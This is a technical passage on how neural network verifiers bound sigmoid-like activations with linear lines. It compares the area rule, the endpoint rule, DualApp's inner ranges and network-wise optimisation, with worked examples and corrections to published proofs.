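The area rule and the endpoint rule both treat the input interval [l, u] as the range of values the neuron receives. Beyond the first hidden layer the true range is usually narrower, because the verifier computes [l, u] from lines that already over-approximate the earlier neurons. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *DualApp* that a line can therefore be the tightest on [l, u] and still be loose on the inputs the neuron really receives. Most of them had also worked on NeWise, whose endpoint rule is especially sensitive to this problem.

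### The actual domain and the overestimated domain

They define the actual domain of a neuron as the interval [a, b], where a is the smallest and b the largest value that its input z takes over all allowed network inputs, with the true activation functions in every earlier layer:

a = min z(x) and b = max z(x), over all x within ε of x₀.

The overestimated domain is the verifier's input interval [l, u], which contains [a, b]. In the first hidden layer, z is a weighted sum of the network's inputs, so the two intervals are equal. In deeper layers, finding a and b exactly is as hard as the verification problem.

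Wu and colleagues measure the difference on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and two outputs. When the verifier uses tangents at the ends of the interval in the first layer, it gets input intervals in the second layer that are 15% and 21% wider than the actual domains. Its ranges for the two outputs are each 72% too wide. Wu and colleagues call this build-up of loose lines and wide intervals a dual overestimation effect.

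Some of the excess also comes from the choice of lines. When they redraw the lines for all four hidden neurons, using tangents that pass through the opposite ends of the curve, the second-layer intervals are 14% and 17% too wide instead of 15% and 21%. The first-layer intervals are exact in both cases, so this gain comes only from the new lines. The excess for the two outputs falls from 72% to 67% and 49%, which reflects the new lines in both layers.

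Running backsubstitution separately for every neuron does not remove the excess, because the result still depends on the lines in earlier layers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, still describes this method as the tightest of several ways to compute the intervals.

### One neuron with three intervals

Wu and colleagues show how a rule can choose a looser line when the interval is too wide. They consider a neuron whose actual domain is [−1, 1] and compare the tightest upper lines for the intervals [−1, 1], [−1.5, 1.5] and [−2, 2]. Following the endpoint rule, they treat the tangent at the right end of each interval as the tightest. Each widening moves the touching point to the right and raises the line everywhere on [−1, 1].

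The table applies the example to the sigmoid and adds a fourth interval. Both area columns give the area between the line and the curve over the actual domain [−1, 1] only. The last two columns show the best result DualApp's rule, explained below, could achieve if it were given the actual domain.

| Input interval | Endpoint line touches at | Area over [−1, 1] | DualApp's line touches at | Area over [−1, 1] |
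|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.069 | 1 | 0.069 |
| [−1.5, 1.5] | 1.5 | 0.188 | 1 | 0.069 |
| [−2, 2] | 2 | 0.342 | 1 | 0.069 |
| [−4, 4] | 4 | 0.823 | 1.54 | 0.199 |

On [−2, 2] the endpoint rule's line encloses five times as much area as the tangent at 1 does, although that tangent is also valid there and stays valid until the left end of the interval reaches about −2.22. Up to that point, the wide interval does harm only because the rule picks a worse line than it needs to. On [−4, 4] the tangent at 1 cuts below the curve on the left, and no valid tangent touches further left than 1.54. Knowing the actual domain does not make the excluded tangents valid, so only a narrower input interval would help.

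The area rule is affected much less in this example. Its upper line for [−2, 2] encloses an area of 0.055 over [−1, 1], which is less than the tangent at 1 encloses.

### What the theorems establish

Theorem 1 in *DualApp* compares two input intervals, one inside the other, that both contain the actual domain. It states that for any pair of lines valid on the wider interval, some pair valid on the narrower one is at least as tight on the actual domain. This is true because the same two lines remain valid on the narrower interval.

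The published proof is meant to establish a stronger result, but it fails. It lowers the upper line by the difference between the sigmoid's largest values on the two intervals. Shrinking [−2, 2] to [−1.5, 1.5] reduces the largest value by 0.063. The line 0.2041z + 0.5273 touches the curve near z = 0.92, so lowering it by 0.063 puts it below the curve there. The proof's last step assumes that the original line is above the sigmoid's maximum throughout the narrower interval, which is true of the constant line 0.881 but not of this sloping one.

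Their second theorem is more useful. If the sigmoid is concave from b to u, the tangent at b is at least as low, everywhere on the actual domain, as any tangent that touches the curve between b and u. The other tangents are less steep and lie above the curve at b, so they stay above the tangent at b at every input to the left of b. This holds whether one measures tightness by area or by output range. The theorem rules out touching points beyond b, provided that the tangent at b is valid on [l, u], but it does not rank those to the left of b.

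In a deep network, a line that is tighter on a neuron's whole actual domain can still give a worse certified bound, because the proof can depend on values the neuron never receives. In the chain from the previous section, the first neuron receives values in [−2, 2] and the second receives 5σ(z) − 2.5. With least-area lines on the first neuron, the second neuron's input interval is ±2.18, while its actual domain is ±1.90. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on the second neuron's output, whose true maximum is 0.870. The tangent at 1.90 is lower on the actual domain than the tangent at 2.18. But backsubstitution evaluates the line at 2.18, which the first neuron's line permits, and the tangent at 1.90 gives a bound of 0.901 there, compared with 0.898 for the tangent at 2.18.

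### How DualApp chooses a line

Since the actual domain is out of reach, DualApp brackets it. The input interval [l, u] contains it, and an inner range [p, q], which the tool obtains by running the network on allowed inputs, lies inside it. For each neuron, the tool proceeds as follows:

1. It computes [l, u] from the lines of the earlier layers, like any other verifier.
2. It finds the inner range [p, q].
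3. Where the chord over [l, u] is a valid upper or lower line, it uses the chord.
4. For an upper line that is not the chord, it tries the tangent at q and checks it against the curve at l. If the tangent is too low there, it uses the tangent that passes through the left end of the curve.
5. For a lower line that is not the chord, it does the same with the tangent at p and the right end of the curve.

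A poor inner range can make the line loose but never invalid, because the range only suggests where the line should touch. Every validity check uses [l, u], which provably contains all the values the neuron can receive. The printed formulas contain a mistake here. For the upper line, they draw the fallback tangent through the curve at p instead of l. With [l, u] = [−2, 2] and p = −1, that tangent has height 0.033 at −2, where the sigmoid is 0.119, so it is not a valid upper bound. The matching formula for the lower line correctly uses u.

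Wu and colleagues offer two ways to find the inner range. One is to draw random inputs from the allowed box, run each through the network, and record the smallest and largest z at every neuron. The same samples work for all neurons, so this takes one run of the network per sample.

The other method uses gradients. For each neuron, the tool computes how z changes with each network input at x₀, then takes a single step that lowers z, moving every coordinate by the same amount. The value of z at the new input becomes p, and a step in the opposite direction gives q. This needs a separate gradient for every neuron, so it is slower on large networks.

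### Results on 84 networks

They collected and trained 84 fully connected and convolutional networks with sigmoid, tanh or arctan activations on three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). The baselines were NeWise, VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier, which all use fixed rules. For each network they averaged the certified radius over 100 images, using 1,000 random samples per image to estimate the inner ranges.

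The table summarises DualApp's gain in average certified radius on the 33 networks in the main text of the paper.

| Compared with | Median gain, 17 sigmoid networks | Range, 17 sigmoid networks | Range, 16 tanh and arctan networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeWise | 3% | −3% to 23% | 21% to 43% |
| VeriNet | 5% | 0.5% to 29% | 0.2% to 3% |
| DeepCert | 7% | 0.2% to 30% | 0% to 41% |
| RobustVerifier | 19% | 3% to 71% | 5% to 27% |

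The headline figure of 71.22% comes from a comparison with RobustVerifier, usually the weakest baseline on the sigmoid networks, on an eight-layer convolutional network for clothing images. On that network NeWise certified a larger radius than DualApp, 0.1455 against 0.1412. This was the only one of the 33 networks where DualApp lost. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to NeWise being optimal on monotonic networks, whose outputs only rise or only fall as an input grows.

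Someone who already had all four tools would gain less from DualApp than the table suggests, because its median gain over the best baseline on each sigmoid network is about 2%. But DualApp's users don't need to know in advance which baseline will do best, which is an advantage over any single fixed rule.

The sampling version took 3 to 42 times as long as the baselines on the sigmoid networks, but never more than 44 seconds. Wu and colleagues call the extra time negligible compared with the improvement. That is fair for a few images, but less so for a large network or a verifier that must bound many small regions.

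On 16 sigmoid networks, finding the inner range with gradients always gave a larger certified radius than random sampling, but took longer. With random sampling, the radius rose with the number of samples up to about 1,000, then levelled off. With gradients, the best step was about 0.45ε, less than half the largest step allowed.

### Does the gain come from loose intervals?

That best step is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, z is linear in the network's inputs, so a step of ε finds the actual domain exactly, while a step of 0.45ε finds an inner range only 45% as wide. If the aim were to get as close as possible to the actual domain, the full step should work best. *A Tale of Two Approximations* (2023), a later version of the same work, also found 0.45ε best on a network with one hidden layer, where z is linear in the inputs for every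 hidden neuron.

The two earlier rules suggest another explanation. On a first-layer neuron, a step of zero makes p and q equal to the midpoint of the interval, so DualApp draws exactly VeriNet's least-area lines. A step of ε makes them equal to l and u, so DualApp draws exactly NeWise's endpoint lines. Intermediate steps place the touching point between these two choices. At least in the first layer, then, changing the step length moves DualApp between the area rule and the endpoint rule, and an intermediate step does best.

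Random sampling produces bounds close to those of the area rule on fully connected networks. Consider a first-layer neuron that receives all 784 pixels of a digit image, with weights drawn from a normal distribution. The effects of the pixel changes in a random sample mostly cancel, so the most extreme of 1,000 samples reaches only about 8% of the way from the midpoint to the end of the interval. Ten thousand samples would reach about 10%, so the levelling-off at 1,000 samples does not show that the inner range is close to the actual domain. The similarity to the area rule also fits the results, since DualApp's radius was closer to VeriNet's than to NeWise's on five of the six fully connected sigmoid networks.

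One of the 17 sigmoid networks has a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, so every input interval is exact and there is no overestimated domain to correct. DualApp still certified a radius 10% larger than NeWise's and 1.6% larger than VeriNet's, so loose intervals cannot explain either gain.

Overestimated input intervals may account for part of DualApp's gain in deeper networks. Its gain over VeriNet was 7%, 9%, 10% and 29% on convolutional digit networks with 4, 5, 6 and 8 layers, and intervals generally become looser with depth. But wide intervals also increase the differences between valid lines, so any better rule would gain more there. To separate the two effects, one could compute a small network's actual domains exactly and give them to DualApp as inner ranges. If overestimation is part of the explanation, the certified radius should then be largest.

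### Comparison with optimised lines

None of the four baselines in the 2022 experiments adjusts its lines to improve the certified bound. Wu and colleagues mention such optimisation but set it aside as too slow. *A Tale of Two Approximations* reports an average gain of 10.64% in certified radius. It also compares DualApp on 24 networks with α,β-CROWN and ERAN, a verifier from the ETH Zurich group. DualApp's advantage grew with ε.

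For tanh networks, a comparison with α,β-CROWN may not involve optimised lines. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) found that CROWN optimised the lines for sigmoid by default but had no such option for tanh. The paper also tuned the lines automatically, using a different method from DualApp, and its gains over CROWN, like DualApp's, tended to grow with ε. On a convolutional sigmoid network for colour photographs, tuning raised the certified bound from −15.6 to −5.5 at ε = 0.0313 but left it unchanged at ε = 0.0039. An advantage that grows with ε is therefore weak evidence for inner ranges in particular.

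## The fourth view: only the bound at the network's output counts

A verifier that uses the area rule, the endpoint rule or DualApp chooses each line by considering one neuron, and no such rule gives the best result on every trained network. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues concluded that tightness at each neuron is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tight result, and they proposed measuring tightness at the network's output instead.

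Take a network f, an input x₀ and a radius ε. Let f_L and f_U be linear functions of the input that enclose the network, so that f_L,s(x) ≤ f_s(x) ≤ f_U,s(x) for every output s and every allowed x. Their Definition 3 calls the pair network-wise tightest if, for every other such pair (f̂_L, f̂_U) and every output s,

min f_L,s(x) ≥ min f̂_L,s(x) and max f_U,s(x) ≤ max f̂_U,s(x),

where x ranges over the allowed inputs. The definition covers any activation function and any ℓp distance.

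Read literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. Constants are linear functions, and no pair of linear bounds gives a tighter output range than the constants equal to each output's true minimum and maximum. The definition is meaningful only if f_L and f_U come from composing one upper and one lower line per neuron, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it.

Their Theorem 1 states that a network-wise tighter approximation always gives a more precise verification result. The proof assumes that the verifier bounds each score separately and accepts the network as robust when

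min f_L,s₀(x) > max f_U,s(x)

for the correct class s₀ and every rival s. Switching to a tighter pair can only raise the left side and lower the right side, so the tighter pair proves everything that the looser one proves. Because the inequalities in the definition are not strict, "at least as precise" would be more accurate than "more precise". If one choice of lines is tighter at every radius, it also gives a certified radius at least as large. The theorem is almost a restatement of the definition, which compares the same numbers as the robustness test. It doesn't say how to find such lines.

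### The search over all slopes and intercepts

To find them, Zhang and colleagues treat every line in the network as unknown. A neuron has four unknowns, the slopes α_L and α_U and the intercepts β_L and β_U. For the lower bound on output s, the problem is to

maximise, over all slopes and intercepts, the smallest value of A_L,s x + B_L,s over the allowed inputs x,

subject to two conditions for each neuron in each hidden layer:

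- α_L z + β_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ α_U z + β_U for every z in the neuron's input interval [l, u]
- l is the smallest value of the neuron's own lower linear bound A_L x + B_L, and u is the largest value of its upper linear bound A_U x + B_U

Conversely, the upper bound on output s comes from minimising the largest value of A_U,s x + B_U,s. One of the test networks has 3,000 hidden neurons, so it has 12,000 unknowns. Only half of these are effectively free, because each slope has one best intercept.

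The coefficients A and B are computed from the lines layer by layer. In a lower bound, a positive weight w contributes w(α_L(A_L x + B_L) + β_L), where A_L and B_L belong to the neuron in the previous layer. By the sign rule, a negative weight contributes w(α_U(A_U x + B_U) + β_U). Zhang and colleagues' general formulas pair negative weights with A_L and B_L instead, which does not always give a valid bound. Their formulas for networks with one hidden layer are correct, as are the corresponding ones in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which studies this way of composing lines under the name linear bound propagation.

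Linear bound propagation works forwards and passes through each layer once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of layers rather than to the square of that number. With the same lines, it gives looser bounds than backsubstitution because it fixes a separate linear bound for each neuron before adding the neurons up, which stops some terms from cancelling. The best lines for one method may not be the best for the other.

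### Lowering an upper line everywhere

Sometimes one line can be shown to be at least as good as another without a search. Consider a network with one hidden layer, and suppose that two upper lines for the same neuron satisfy h′(z) ≤ h(z) throughout [l, u]. In a lower bound on the output, the verifier uses the upper line only where the neuron's coefficient is negative. Replacing h with h′ therefore never lowers the linear bound at any allowed input x, so the minimum over x cannot fall. By the same reasoning, raising a lower line throughout [l, u] cannot lower the minimum either.

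In a deeper network, the better line also narrows the next layer's input intervals or leaves them unchanged. Every line already drawn there remains valid, so the verifier can keep it, and the same argument applies to the layer after that.

The guarantee can fail if the verifier recomputes the lines in later layers by a fixed rule. On [1, 3], the area rule gives the tangent at 2 as the upper bound. If a better line in an earlier layer narrows the interval to [1, 2.9], the rule gives the tangent at 1.95. At 2.9, the new tangent has height 0.979 and the old one 0.975, so the upper bound is looser there even though the interval is narrower. The theorem of Lyu and colleagues avoids this case by comparing two complete sets of lines, one of which is at least as tight as the other at every neuron.

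### Self-consistency

Their theorem also requires the verifier to use the same lines to compute the input intervals as to bound the output, a condition they call self-consistency. Their result that backsubstitution attains the exact optimum of the linear program also depends on this condition.

The condition matters for the linear program because a general solver can use the constraint that each z lies in [l, u] as well as the lines. If the same lines produced l and u, this constraint is redundant because the lines already keep z inside the interval. If other lines produced the interval, it may exclude values that the current lines allow. The solver can then find a better bound than backsubstitution, which uses only the lines.

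The proof in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* shows where the theorem on tighter lines needs the condition. It describes an upper line by its heights at the two ends of the interval, r_l at l and r_u at u. The height of the line at z is then

[(u − z) · r_l + (z − l) · r_u] / (u − l).

As long as z is between l and u, the weights u − z and z − l are both non-negative, so lowering either end of the line lowers it at z. The calculation sets z to the worst-case value that the earlier lines allow. If the same lines were used to compute l and u, this value stays in the interval, because l and u are its minimum and maximum. If l and u come from different lines, z can exceed u. The weight u − z is then negative, so lowering the left end of the line raises it at z.

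In the chain from the earlier sections, a tighter line can give a worse bound. Suppose the verifier uses endpoint lines on the first neuron to compute the second neuron's input interval, ±1.90. It then switches to least-area lines on the first neuron, which allow inputs up to 2.18, to bound the second neuron's output from above. If the second neuron's upper line is the constant 0.870, the bound is 0.870. The tangent at 1.90 is below this constant everywhere else in the interval, but it rises to 0.901 at 2.18, so the bound becomes 0.901.

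Such a verifier is still sound, because each line is valid on an interval proven to contain everything the neuron receives, whichever lines were used in the proof. Giving up self-consistency therefore loses the two guarantees but lets the verifier use different lines for each quantity it bounds. FROWN, the search tool of Lyu and colleagues, depends on this freedom. Its standard mode optimises a separate set of lines for each neuron whose input it bounds, while a faster mode optimises one set for a group of neurons. According to the documentation, larger groups give looser bounds, as one would expect if different neurons need different lines.

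### Why area cannot stand in for the output bound

The results on tighter lines do not cover two lines that cross, and all supporting lines on the same side of a sigmoid cross one another. The certified bound depends on the line's height at the worst-case value of z, which the rest of the network determines. The area rule is right if that value is the midpoint of the interval, and the endpoint rule is right if it is the endpoint where the line is exact. A smaller area guarantees a better output bound only when the line is lower everywhere.

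Salman and colleagues observe that a verifier can select the lines for each neuron independently. Any valid line at one neuron can indeed be combined with any valid line at another in the same layer, but how good a line is depends on the other lines chosen. Changing the line at one neuron can move the worst-case input, which changes the point where the height of every other neuron's line matters.

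Two outputs of the same network can also have different worst cases. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ as before, and let the outputs be

y₁ = σ(z₁) and y₂ = σ(z₁) − 2σ(z₂).

The lower bounds on both outputs use the first neuron's lower line. For y₁, the worst case is z₁ = −2, so only the line's height at −2 matters. For y₂, with the tangent at 2 as the second neuron's upper line, the worst case is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which gives z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2, so the first neuron's line matters at 0.

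| Lower line of the first neuron | Height at −2 | Height at 0 | Lower bound on y₁ | Lower bound on y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tangent at −2 | 0.119 | 0.329 | 0.119 | −1.432 |
| tangent at −1.49 | 0.107 | 0.407 | 0.107 | −1.355 |
| steepest supporting line | 0.065 | 0.473 | 0.065 | −1.289 |

The area rule selects the line in the last row, and the endpoint rule selects the line in the first row. Each of these lines is the best of the three for one of the outputs, y₁ or y₂, and the worst for the other.

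### One hidden layer is tractable, two are not

With one hidden layer, the allowed inputs fix every interval [l, u] in advance, and the sign of each neuron's output weight determines whether the verifier uses that neuron's upper or lower line. For any fixed input x, the bound on the output is a linear function of the slopes and intercepts, with known coefficients. The certified bound is the minimum of these functions over all allowed x, so it is concave in the slopes and intercepts, and any local maximum is also a global maximum.

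A line is valid if αz + β is on the correct side of σ(z) at every z in the interval. For each z this is a linear condition on α and β, so the set of valid lines is convex. The problem is therefore to maximise a concave function over a convex set, and any local maximum is also a global maximum. Zhang and colleagues solve it by gradient steps that move the point where each line touches the curve. Within a curved part of the sigmoid, each touching point corresponds to exactly one slope, so optimising over these points doesn't create local maxima that aren't global.

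With two hidden layers, the lines in the first layer determine the intervals in the second, and averaging two valid choices of lines can give an invalid one. Suppose one choice of first-layer lines puts the left end of a second-layer interval at −2.22. The tangent to the sigmoid at 1, which is 0.1966z + 0.5344, meets the curve again at −2.22, so it is a valid upper line. Suppose another choice puts the left end at −4. The tangent at 1.54, which is 0.1454z + 0.5996, is then valid.

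If both choices have the same worst-case input, averaging the first-layer lines puts the left end at −3.11. The average of the two second-layer lines is 0.1710z + 0.5670, which equals 0.035 at −3.11. The sigmoid is 0.043 there, so the averaged line is not a valid upper bound, and the set of allowed choices is therefore not convex.

The objective is no longer concave either, because the output's coefficients contain products of slopes from the two layers. Averaging the slope pairs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) gives (0.15, 0.15), whose product, 0.0225, is less than the average of the two products, 0.025. Averaging (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1) gives the same pair, but the average of their products is only 0.02, so the product is neither concave nor convex. A search can therefore stop at lines that no small change improves, even though better lines exist. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty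 to the accumulated constraints on the intervals, and they cite a proof by Lyu and colleagues that the problem is non-convex even when the verifier optimises the bounds of one neuron at a time.

They also conclude that solving the problem for such networks is impractical. That is too strong if it means that searching isn't worthwhile. Because the problem is non-convex, a search isn't guaranteed to find the best lines, but each set of valid lines it tries still gives a sound bound, and the verifier can keep the tightest bound.

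### One set of lines may not be best for every output

Definition 3 requires a single approximation to be at least as good as every other at every output and in both directions. If all outputs share one set of lines, such an approximation may not exist, even with one hidden layer. In the network with outputs y₁ and y₂, the best possible lower bound on y₁ is 0.119. A line that achieves it must equal the sigmoid at −2, so its height at 0 is at most 0.329. The best possible lower bound on y₂ is −1.289, which requires a height of 0.473 at 0. No valid line meets both requirements, so no shared set of lines is network-wise tightest.

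With one hidden layer, the two directions do not conflict at a single output, because the output's lower and upper bounds use different lines for each neuron. If the neuron's coefficient is positive, the lower bound uses the lower line and the upper bound uses the upper line. A negative coefficient swaps the two lines.

In a deeper network, the lower and upper bounds on the output may both need the same line for a neuron. Take the output σ(w₁) − σ(w₂), where w₁ and w₂ both lie in [1, 3] and a first-layer neuron enters both with weight 1. With endpoint lines, each second-layer neuron has a lower line of slope 0.111 and an upper line of slope 0.045. In the lower bound on the output, the first-layer neuron has coefficient 0.111 − 0.045 = 0.066, so the verifier uses its lower line. In the upper bound the coefficient is −0.066, so the verifier uses the lower line again. The other neurons may give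 the two bounds different worst-case inputs, and then the bounds may need different lower lines for this neuron. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related point about ReLU networks. The slope of a neuron's lower line affects the upper bound on the output wherever the neuron's coefficient is negative, so the search for the upper bound must optimise that slope too.

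Even when a network-wise tightest set of lines exists, it may not give the tightest bound on the margin. The two-neuron network of the earlier sections has margin 0.5 + 2σ(z₁) − σ(z₂). Suppose this is the difference between a correct class with score 0.5 + 2σ(z₁) and a rival with score σ(z₂). Endpoint lines give the exact range of each score, so they are network-wise tightest. The separate test in Theorem 1 still fails with these lines, because the lower bound on the correct class's score is 0.738 and the upper bound on the rival's is 0.881. It also fails with least-area lines, which give looser bounds of 0.629 and 0.935, as the theorem predicts. If the verifier bounds the margin as a single expression, however, both sets prove robustness, and the least-area lines give the tighter lower bound, 0.102 against 0.068 for the endpoint lines.

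In their example, Zhang and colleagues apply the definition to an extra output neuron that computes the margin, which fixes this for one rival class. With several rival classes there are several margins, and these can conflict just as y₁ and y₂ can.

The conflicts disappear if the verifier chooses lines separately for each target, where a target is the lower or upper bound on one output or one margin. It can then use the tangent at −2 for y₁ and the steepest line for y₂, and obtain both 0.119 and −1.289. Each target is a single number, so the verifier can always rank two sets of lines. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for one hidden layer already works this way, since it optimises the lower bound of one chosen output and needs another run for the upper bound.

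In deeper networks, the verifier can also optimise both ends of every neuron's input interval. Narrowing an interval only adds to the valid lines at that neuron, so tightening the intervals does not conflict with tightening the final bound, provided that the verifier searches for the later lines instead of redrawing them by a fixed rule. Once it has computed the intervals, it can hold them fixed while it optimises the output, which removes the invalid averages described above but not the products of slopes. Optimising the intervals takes more computation because each end needs its own search through all the earlier layers. A hidden layer of 20 neurons, the width of several FROWN test networks, needs 40 such searches.

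## Why the best line for each neuron can give a worse bound for the network

The least-area lines are closer to a neuron's curve, on average, than any other valid lines. Yet a verifier that uses them can fail to prove a property that it proves with looser lines. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two inputs and two sigmoid neurons. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and the neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, as in the two-neuron network of the earlier sections. The output weights are different, and the margin is

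7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂).

Both input intervals are [−2, 2]. They are exact, so the overestimated domains of the third view play no part here.

The weights 7 and −1 follow from the margin ranges that Zhang and colleagues report, [−0.079, 6.073] with least-area lines and [0.177, 5.817] with endpoint lines. The two lower bounds give two equations whose only solution is 7 and −1. These weights also reproduce both upper bounds.

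### One margin and four pairs of lines

To bound the margin from below, the verifier needs a lower line for the first neuron and an upper line for the second. With the least-area lines,

margin ≥ 7(0.2041z₁ + 0.4727) − (0.2041z₂ + 0.5273) = 2.7815 + 1.2243x₁ + 1.6324x₂.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it is −0.075, so the verifier proves nothing. With the endpoint lines, which are the tangents at −2 and 2,

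margin ≥ 1.6335 + 0.6300x₁ + 0.8399x₂.

The minimum is at the same corner and equals 0.164, which proves robustness, although these lines enclose about six times as much area.

Neither rule gives the best result. If the verifier uses the endpoint line for the first neuron and the least-area line for the second,

margin ≥ 1.7770 + 0.5309x₁ + 0.9390x₂,

and the bound rises to 0.307. The true minimum of the margin is 0.334, also at x₁ = x₂ = −1, and no choice of lines closes the remaining gap. The table includes the opposite mixture, which is the worst of the four.

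| First neuron's lower line | Second neuron's upper line | Loss at first neuron | Loss at second neuron | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| least-area | least-area | 0.382 | 0.027 | −0.075 |
| endpoint | endpoint | 0 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| endpoint | least-area | 0 | 0.027 | 0.307 |
| least-area | endpoint | 0.382 | 0.171 | −0.219 |

Zhang and colleagues find the 0.307 with a gradient search over the touching points. They describe the result as a hybrid that no single existing neuron-wise criterion would select. On [−2, 2], CROWN, DeepCert and VeriNet use the least-area lines, so they would fail to prove this margin positive. NeWise, DeepPoly and DeepZ use the endpoint lines and would succeed.

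The printed values −0.079 and 0.177 differ slightly from −0.075 and 0.164 because of rounding. Truncating every slope and intercept to three decimals reproduces the printed values. This is harmless in an illustration, but a verifier could not do it, because the upper endpoint line would no longer be a valid bound. It becomes 0.104z + 0.670, which is 0.878 at z = 2, below the sigmoid's 0.881.

Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), reversing the signs of both inputs turns a margin of M into 6 − M, so each upper bound on the margin is 6 minus the corresponding lower bound. The best range is therefore [0.307, 5.693], as Zhang and colleagues report.

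### How the worst input separates the two neurons

At the corner x₁ = x₂ = −1, the first neuron receives −2, the left end of its interval, and the second receives 0, the midpoint of its interval. The certified bound depends on the height of the first neuron's lower line at −2 and the height of the second neuron's upper line at 0. The lines' heights elsewhere matter only because they determine which input is worst.

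The endpoint rule makes the first neuron's line exact at −2. The least-area line is 0.055 too low there, and the weight of 7 increases this error to 0.382, which is more than the true margin. For the second neuron, the least-area line is tighter at the midpoint. It is the lowest valid line there by construction, and it is 0.027 above the sigmoid, while the endpoint line is 0.171 above it.

In the earlier network, with margin 0.5 + 2σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), the least-area lines gave a better bound than the endpoint lines, 0.102 against 0.068. The neurons, intervals and worst corner are the same in both networks, so only the weight on the first neuron can explain the change. For a margin cσ(z₁) − σ(z₂) with c ≥ 1, the least-area lines certify 0.0646c − 0.5273 and the endpoint lines certify 0.1192c − 0.6708, so the endpoint lines are better when c exceeds about 2.63. A rule whose only inputs are l and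 u cannot account for c.

The mixture is better than both rules in the earlier network too. It certifies 0.211, about twice what the least-area lines give.

The slope of a line matters even when the line is exact at −2, because it affects where the worst input lies. For the first neuron in the margin 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), any line through the left end of the curve with a slope between 0.029 and 0.105 gives a certified bound of 0.307. The constant 0.119 is also exact at −2, but with this line the margin's bound no longer falls as x₁ decreases. The worst input moves to x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where the second neuron receives 2 and its least-area line is 0.055 too high. The certified bound is then −0.101.

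Zhang and colleagues also give a counterexample for arctan, with x₁ in [−2, −1] and x₂ in [−1, 0]. Lower lines closer to the curve give an output range of [−2.614, −1.572], and lines further from it give the narrower range [−2.496, −1.572]. To within rounding, these are the ranges obtained for 2·arctan(x₁ + x₂) when the lower line is the tangent at −2 and at −3, respectively. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−3, −1], so −2 is its midpoint and −3 its left end. At −3, arctan is −1.249 and the midpoint tangent is −1.307, so the midpoint tangent makes the lower bound looser by twice the difference.

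This example effectively has one neuron, which reaches the end of its interval in the worst case, so the endpoint rule doesn't loosen the bound. The two tangents cross near −2.42, so neither is closer everywhere, and "closer" can only mean closer on average.

### The value at which each line should be tight

The corner argument extends to any network with one hidden layer. Write the margin as

b + c₁σ(z₁) + c₂σ(z₂) + … ,

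with one term for each hidden neuron. Now replace each sigmoid by its lower envelope if its weight is positive and by its upper envelope if its weight is negative. Call the result the relaxed margin, G(x). Every term of G is convex, because a positive multiple of a convex function and a negative multiple of a concave function are both convex. Let x* be an allowed input at which G is smallest, and let zᵢ* be the value that neuron i receives there.

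No choice of lines can certify more than G(x*). Valid lines never cross the envelopes, so at x* the linear bound on the margin is at most G(x*). The certified bound is the minimum of that linear bound over the box, so it is also at most G(x*).

Some choice of lines does certify G(x*). Each neuron's line is tangent to its envelope at zᵢ*, with the envelope's slope there if zᵢ* is an end of the interval. The resulting linear bound equals G at x* and has the same slope there in every input. Since x* minimises the convex function G over the box, no step from x* within the box can decrease G to first order. The same step cannot decrease the linear bound either, so its minimum over the box is at x* and equals G(x*).

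The verifier must choose its lines before the worst input x* is known. With one hidden layer, the best lines chosen in advance give the same bound as lines chosen after x* is known. Mathematicians call this kind of result a minimax theorem.

The argument also shows that in every best set of lines, each line must touch its envelope at zᵢ*, because a gap at any neuron with a non-zero weight would put the linear bound below G(x*) at x*. In the example, G is smallest at the corner, where it is 0.307. The first neuron's line must therefore touch the lower envelope at −2, and the second neuron's line must touch the upper envelope at 0. The second point lies on the envelope's straight segment, so the only candidate for that neuron is the line along the segment.

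Both neuron-wise rules can be read as guesses of zᵢ*. The area rule guesses the midpoint of the interval, and the endpoint rule guesses one of its ends. The table shows the effect of a wrong guess for the upper line on [−2, 2]. Each entry in the last two columns is the height of the line above the envelope. The certified bound falls short of the best one by at least this height times the magnitude of the neuron's weight.

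| Value in the worst case, zᵢ* | Height of the upper envelope | Excess of the least-area line | Excess of the endpoint line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.342 |
| 0 | 0.527 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.731 | less than 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.055 | 0 |

The area rule is the safer guess on this interval. Its line follows the envelope's whole straight segment, so it touches the envelope at every zᵢ* from −2 to 0.92, almost three quarters of the interval. The endpoint line touches it only at 2. When an interval lies entirely on one side of the inflection point, the envelope is either straight or curved throughout. Where it is curved, each rule's line touches it at only one value of zᵢ*.

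How close zᵢ* is to the midpoint depends on how much of the margin the neuron controls. A neuron with a positive weight contributes least at the left end of its interval, but the worst input has to serve all the neurons at once. Suppose that the weights between a large number of inputs and the hidden neurons are independent draws from one normal distribution. Let aᵢ be neuron i's output weight times the slope of its line. In the worst case, the neuron is then on average a fraction

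|aᵢ| / √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

of the way from the midpoint to the end that lowers the margin most. A single neuron is at the end. With 100 neurons of equal influence, each is only about 10% of the way there, and the area rule's guess is nearly right for all of them. Training makes weights far from independent, so this is a rough guide. It does suggest that a few dominant neurons should get lines that are tight near an end, and that the many others should get lines that are tight near the midpoint.

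Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest combining existing criteria while taking into account how a network's weights are distributed.

### Finding the worst case is part of the problem

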